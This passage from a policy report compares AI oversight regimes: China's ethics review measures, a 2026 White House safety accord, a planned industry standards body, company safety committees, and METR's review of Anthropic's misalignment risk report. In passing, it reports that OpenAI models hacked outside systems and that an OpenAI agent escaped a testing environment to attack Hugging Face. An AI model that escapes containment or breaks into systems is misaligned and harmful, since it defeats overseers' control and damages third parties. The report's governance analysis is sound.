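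The experts examine whether the committee followed the rules and assessed the risks reasonably, rather than repeat its review, and they take into account "the requirements of technology development" in China. The company should get their answer within 30 days. Two-thirds of the whole panel must support its opinion, so if three of five experts favour the chemical plant software and two oppose it, the panel has no valid opinion, and the measures don't provide for such a deadlock.

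The company's own committee then makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion. That opinion isn't explicitly binding, but a separate article makes it a violation to carry out a listed project that hasn't passed both reviews, so a negative opinion should stop the project. On paper, this gives the experts more power than the American biosecurity board or the EU's scientific panel, neither of which can stop anything.

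Within 30 days of approval, the company must register the project on a national platform, along with its plan and the results of both reviews. The committee generally rechecks the project at least every six months and can suspend or end it. By 31 March each year, the company reports on its listed projects and its committee's work.

### What happens if the company skips a step

If the Hangzhou company began work without the second review, the 2023 measures would require the responsible agency to punish it, but they set no fine. Chinese law doesn't allow ministries to create new fines in a document of this rank. The AI measures instead refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, confirms that the AI measures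 set no penalties of their own.

The data laws allow very large fines, but only for mishandling data, which the company may not have done. The law on scientific progress covers breaches of research ethics. Officials can order the company to correct the violation, take back public funding, confiscate illegal profits, and in serious cases publicise what it did and bar it from publicly funded research for a time. These penalties would hurt a university badly, but a company that funds its own research and hasn't sold the product yet would lose much less.

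Institutions are also the first to investigate their own violations. If the institution or its head is suspected, a higher department or the provincial science authority investigates instead. Anyone can report a violation, which may help officials find companies that never apply for review, since those companies leave no record in the national register.

For chatbot companies, the more serious threat is probably losing permission to launch. Chinese rules require them to register algorithms that can influence public opinion. *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a guide to the 2023 measures by the law firm Zhong Lun, notes that a working ethics committee is considered during registration, and Geopolitechs says companies must now submit proof of an ethics review.

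### The exemption for registered AI

This registration system also creates the largest gap in the second review. Under Article 26 of the AI measures, a project may not need review by the outside experts if it is already subject to registration or approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and that process also checks ethics. MIIT says the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

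A company developing a powerful chatbot for the public may well be exempt from the second review because it has to register the chatbot anyway, even though the chatbot's clear ability to influence public opinion would seem to require that review. The generative AI rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in China, and don't cover models that it develops and uses only internally. For a new chatbot, the independent check may therefore move from before the research to just before the launch, when the model already exists. The company's own committee would still have to approve the research, but the company could finish even the most capable general-purpose models before any outside expert reviews them.

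A company would have no registration to rely on for a model it never intended to release, so officials could insist on the second review. Whether they have done so is unknown.

### What is known about practice

Neither ministry appears to have published how many AI projects committees or outside experts have reviewed or refused, and there is no public count of penalties. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the experts have ever stopped an AI project, or whether the leading developers have submitted any. A record of no refusals would be hard to interpret, because committees might have persuaded researchers to fix or drop bad proposals early. The government should be able to answer at least some of these questions, since institutions must register their committees and approved listed projects.

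The best available evidence is a survey by Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026) in *Chinese Medical Ethics*. Between May and July 2024 they collected usable answers from 313 institutions that had received national biomedical research grants.

| Type of institution | Surveyed | Had an ethics committee | Committees below the seven-member minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 53 | 100% | None reported |
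| Universities | 99 | 86.9% | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 77.8% | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 19.1% | 13 |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had a committee, and only four of those committees met the minimum size. Yet 67 companies said they had a system for monitoring ethical risks, which suggests that companies' descriptions of their own safeguards are not very informative. Some institutions also told the researchers that review standards were inconsistent and procedures opaque.

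These companies were biomedical grant holders, not AI developers, and they answered about six months after the 2023 measures took effect. More may have complied since. But companies with government grants in a field where ethics review was long established ought to have been among the easiest to bring into the system. AI companies had less experience with ethics review and, in many cases, less need for public money.

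The government was still building the system in 2026. In May, MIIT launched a pilot programme in provinces with national AI industry zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists helping institutions set up committees among the programme's tasks. The programme is also meant to produce at least five standards and a database of risk cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported that in August one of the ministry's research institutes was preparing a service centre to both review AI projects and advise companies.

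Local rules can be even broader than national ones. Chongqing's science bureau (2024) requires ethics review of activities involving the management, development, supply or use of AI. If officials applied this literally, almost any business that used a chatbot would need approval, so they presumably don't. China does enforce other AI rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, and attributes this to requirements for labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

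### A prior check or paperwork

One reason to take the reviews seriously is that, by law, they apply before work begins, cover private research, and let experts chosen by the government stop a listed project. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) describe the second review as a new model for handling the larger ethical risks. The committees must also keep checking projects after approval, which a single permit would not achieve. The reviews could constrain a project like the chemical plant software if provincial officials find out about it and appoint demanding experts.

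But the system depends heavily on the institutions it regulates. Their staff decide whether to apply for review, their committees make the initial and final decisions, and they investigate many of their own violations. In Britain, by contrast, embryo researchers need a licence from a regulator that their employers don't run. The forged approval in the gene-editing case also showed that an approval document proves little if nobody checks it. The 2023 measures list forgery first among the violations, but people outside the institution still have to discover it.

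Officials have mixed motives as well. MIIT leads the work on AI ethics and also promotes the industry, as in its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Provincial governments that want successful AI companies appoint the experts who may have to refuse those companies' projects. A government that promotes a technology can still restrict it, as China does when AI might threaten political control. The reviews are probably most credible for systems that could stir up public opinion, because officials have their own strong reasons to stop those. They have less reason to delay a model that might help China catch up with the United States, and so far no public refusal shows that they would.

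## The White House accord, the planned industry standards body and company safety committees

Chinese officials can appoint outside experts whose refusal is supposed to stop an AI project before it starts. American federal officials have mostly relied on the companies' promises. In September 2026 six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and three of them are planning a standards body that the government would not oversee. OpenAI and Anthropic also have internal bodies with some power over management. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, which the outside auditors in the accord can't do.

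### The accord and its deadlines

President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

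Each company should set up four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the problems it finds get fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own check, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

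Large banks organise their risk management similarly. The controls also apply during training, so the accord as written covers more of the research process than most of the EU's AI Act does. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. He also told reporters that the models' complexity made it very hard for an outsider to get into them, even though the accord's third layer depends on outsiders doing so.

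The accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan lists them, naming SpaceX in place of xAI, which it bought earlier in the year.

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
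| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for them in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines are in an awkward order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The board committees only have to "aim" to meet, and their deadline is the same as the one for the standards, so a committee could be reviewing compliance with rules the company adopted the same day.

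### Whether a moral obligation is enough

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. His praise has some basis, since Congress had passed none of its AI safety bills, while the accord produced a common structure and a set of dates in about two months. It also brought in xAI, the only major frontier company that had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group.

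The case against it is stronger. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Suppose one company tests whether each model can break into hospital networks and holds back any that can, while another only requires an engineer to sign a form saying that someone considered the risk. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies' controls were working as designed.

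The accord therefore completes the first of the six steps and very little of the second. The signatories agree that hacking and biological and chemical threats need controls, but they haven't defined a result that would count as a failure. No legislature or agency has adopted the accord. The auditors could detect problems, but each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings. Participants in the regular meetings could tighten or loosen the standards without anyone else's approval.

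Other laws might give the promises a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements. Either would first have to show that a company's claim was false, which is hard when the terms are this loose. Duball points out that Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

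Events at OpenAI suggest that the weak point may come after problems are detected. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some staff had apparently done what the accord's second layer calls for. The accord adds a board committee that is supposed to hear such warnings, which could help if the warnings reach it.

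The signatories disagree about what should come next. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the accord as a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Trump still opposes new legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

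The government has power over these companies, as its June export-control order against two Anthropic models showed. Fortune (2026) reported that the government worked with the company on security before letting the models back on the market. But outsiders can't easily tell what standard a company has to meet. In August officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others to review a framework for evaluating models, but wouldn't publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". His criticism was fair, because nobody outside the review could check whether officials were applying the framework evenly.

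### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were already working on a standards body when they signed. The idea goes back to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body to set standards for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to take part to deploy a model in the United States, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The body could also slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

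Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision. Google had called for something similar in June. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) proposed an independent organisation, backed by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to set standards and verify voluntary audits.

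The companies' plan lost its federal part over the summer. The White House had considered a similar plan, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

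The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 adds in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) that the authority would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. The founders were still discussing whether it should test models itself, as a centre in the Commerce Department does now. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about running it.

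Certifying auditors is probably the most useful of these tasks. Illinois, for example, may not have enough qualified people to carry out the audits it requires. A common rule on incident reports would also help, because each company now decides which of its failures to describe and how.

### How the law gives the financial regulator its force

FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires brokerage firms to join it, and they have no alternative. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them and investigates suspected violations. The firms' fees support its budget of about $1.3 billion.

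Suppose a broker called Hale Securities hides charges from its customers. FINRA's inspectors examine the records and bring a case. FINRA can fine Hale, make it repay the customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. Hale can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge of financial markets, and finally to a federal court. If Hale loses every appeal against a permanent bar, it has to close, because it can't lawfully trade securities for customers unless it belongs to FINRA.

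The SEC also supervises FINRA's rules and requires a majority of FINRA's board to be independent of the industry. A major rule change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. This process is much faster than amending a statute, and it solves some of the problem Illinois created by writing a compute figure into law.

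| | FINRA | Planned AI authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory under federal law | No legal requirement to join |
| Federal oversight | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None planned |
| Inspection | Its own staff examine firms | Certified auditors; its own testing undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension, permanent bar | Not set out |

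The power to penalize members matters less than whether membership is compulsory. The standards body's founders could write fines into a membership contract, and a member would then owe them. But a company facing a fine larger than membership was worth could resign and release its model the next day, and a company that never joined could release its model without resigning from anything. FINRA's permanent bar is a serious threat only because Congress made it illegal for brokers to do business without membership.

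Even the American brokers' system was voluntary until 1983, when Congress made membership compulsory. Congress had authorised self-governing associations of brokers in 1938 and allowed their members to refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Staying out was therefore expensive, as it was for countries under the ozone treaty's trade rules. An AI authority has no equivalent discount to withhold, though insurers or large customers might one day insist on its certificate.

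Antitrust law is a further difficulty, because rivals who agree to delay their products may be breaking it even if their reasons are good. FINRA can coordinate competitors because Congress authorized the arrangement by statute. A private AI authority could probably publish testing methods without much legal risk, but an agreement among its three founders to hold back a model would be easier to attack as collusion. The power Hassabis wanted most, to slow the industry when necessary, is therefore the one that most needs legislation.

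### What a regulator on this model would need

Thomas proposes that Congress create a new agency and require every company above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending to join a supervised body. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to complete further tests before release. If the developer released the model without them, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could go to court if the body did nothing.

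The plan addresses companies' most common complaint, that careful ones lose business to careless ones. Its weakness is that the industry has so few companies. FINRA can expel one of 3,000 brokers with little effect on the market. An AI body might have only a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, and would have to discipline a company that paid a large part of its budget. Thomas replies that a few companies are easier to watch than thousands, and that independent directors and an active agency can counter their influence. He is right about watching them, but punishing them would still take unusual courage.

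Self-regulation in finance has sometimes failed badly. Thomas mentions a 1994 scandal over share prices, which led the SEC to require more diverse boards, and the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who hid among thousands of other dealers. Nguyen and colleagues draw a closer comparison with the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings, which undermined public trust in them.

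They propose separating the work by who pays for it. No money from AI companies would go to the people who define what "safe" means. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Companies would also sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. At present, evaluators get access at a company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time.

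Nguyen and colleagues also point out that testing a frontier model, unlike FINRA's inspections of brokers, may produce national secrets, such as a new way to attack a power grid. The testing body would hold such findings for every major company, which would make it a prime target for spies. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which results the public sees, which only the company sees and which the government classifies. Without such rules, officials would be tempted to classify too much, and the public would lose its main way of judging the body.

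Because there is no settled science of testing frontier models, one proposal is to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model on one day. Auditors under the White House accord likewise assess controls. But under the accord the companies decide which processes are good enough, and an audit of processes is worth having only if someone independent makes that decision.

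Brookings had asked for enforceable standards before the accord existed. After AI executives offered G7 leaders a common framework in June, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) urged the leaders to accept, provided governments and civil society also helped write the standards. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that developers shouldn't set safety standards alone and that a government authority should have the final say, citing developers who have retreated from their own commitments over the past year.

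The FRONTIER Act, still in committee, would supply some of what the industry's plan lacks, including federally licensed verifiers and daily fines. California's SB 813, as Thomas described it in April 2026, would instead have rewarded companies with some protection from lawsuits if they passed checks by private verifiers licensed by a state commission. The companies most worried about lawsuits would have the best reason to apply, but a reckless company could decline, so Thomas thinks the bill couldn't stop the race.

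### Bodies inside the companies

OpenAI already had something like the accord's fourth layer. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to object. OpenAI agreed with them to keep its Safety and Security Committee at the Foundation, with power to require safety measures and to halt a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the business's directors must consider the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

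The Foundation's board appoints the committee from among its own directors, most of whom have also sat on the board of the business. The exception is the chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who can attend the business's board meetings but not vote. In November 2025 he told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for delays until safeguards were in place, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release. The agreements with the two elected attorneys general make the committee harder to abolish quietly and give those officials a reason to ask questions if OpenAI ignores it.

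A safety committee's power to block a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agent escaped from a testing environment before any release decision. The committee could have demanded safer testing, but only if someone had told it about the danger beforehand.

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. A positive finding would have ended some of Microsoft's rights, including its share of OpenAI's revenue. The panel couldn't have stopped any research, and when the companies announced it they didn't say who would choose its members. Its authority came from the contract, so the two companies could remove it by agreement. In April 2026 they revised the contract so that the revenue-share payments run until 2030 whatever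 OpenAI's technology achieves. This seems to have left the panel with nothing to decide, apparently before it had decided anything.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has influence through its power to elect some of the company's directors. Its trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. By spring 2026 the directors they had chosen made up a majority of the board. The trust can't block a model directly. It could elect directors willing to refuse a release or replace the chief executive, but this would take longer than most decisions about a model allow. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. There is no public sign that the trust has ever stopped a release.

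The trust also did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its best-known safety promise in February 2026. Since 2023, the company's policy had committed it not to train or release more capable models until it had safeguards to match, even if that meant pausing alone. Thomas quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Time magazine, the new policy still provides for delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders think the company is ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

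Anthropic could have kept its original promise and accepted losing business, though Thomas concludes that competition left it no choice. The promise was valuable because keeping it might mean such a loss. But Thomas is right that the promise was unlikely to last, because Anthropic had written the rule, interpreted it and could repeal it. The company did repeal it once keeping it looked expensive. Anthropic has the same control over its later rule requiring a 14-day wait between models.

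### What an outside reviewer could do at Anthropic

The new policy relies more heavily on risk reports, which outsiders can check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk.

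This is much more useful than a simple pass or fail. If METR is right, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve, even if Anthropic's conduct gets no worse. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

On 5 November METR published a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

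Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not its observations of current models. METR's findings may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic didn't have to accept them, and it gave a reason that didn't depend on them.

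METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying it might help other developers move faster. The company under review decided what to remove, so other researchers can't check METR's central estimate. Anthropic's reason may well be good, and the government might have insisted on the same redactions. METR also had no power to order better monitoring or delay a model, and it needs the company's permission to look again.

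An outside reviewer in this position can still embarrass a company, which matters more when the company is about to go public. The reviewer can also give a future regulator a record of what the company knew and when. Amodei's embedded evaluators would improve the evidence, but the company would still make the decision.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with it. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government.

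On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement that did not name any algorithms or announce a pause. They said they were withholding their methods, had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The two companies had found weaknesses independently, which supports her point.

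The NSA had tried something similar when academics began to publish on cryptography in the 1970s. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that presenting such work might break export law. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on a device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. The agency's director then asked for talks with researchers, and the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group.

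In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask them to change or withhold material, explaining why as far as secrecy allowed. If an author and the agency disagreed, a five-member advisory committee would examine the paper and make a recommendation, but the author could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought any such restraint was unnecessary and would damage research. Some cryptographers sent in papers during the 1980s, and the agency seems to have asked for few changes.

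The 1981 scheme was milder than the reported request of 2026. It covered finished papers, as the American biosecurity board's review of the bird flu studies did, whereas the NSA now wanted to stop work that might produce new findings. It also let researchers who disagreed take the dispute to a committee. Public reports of the 2026 request describe no such committee, and no date or condition for ending the pause.

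Both requests were voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic had more reason to take theirs seriously. An author who turned down the NSA's advice in 1981 faced no penalty under the scheme. The two companies were dealing with a government that had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market six months earlier.
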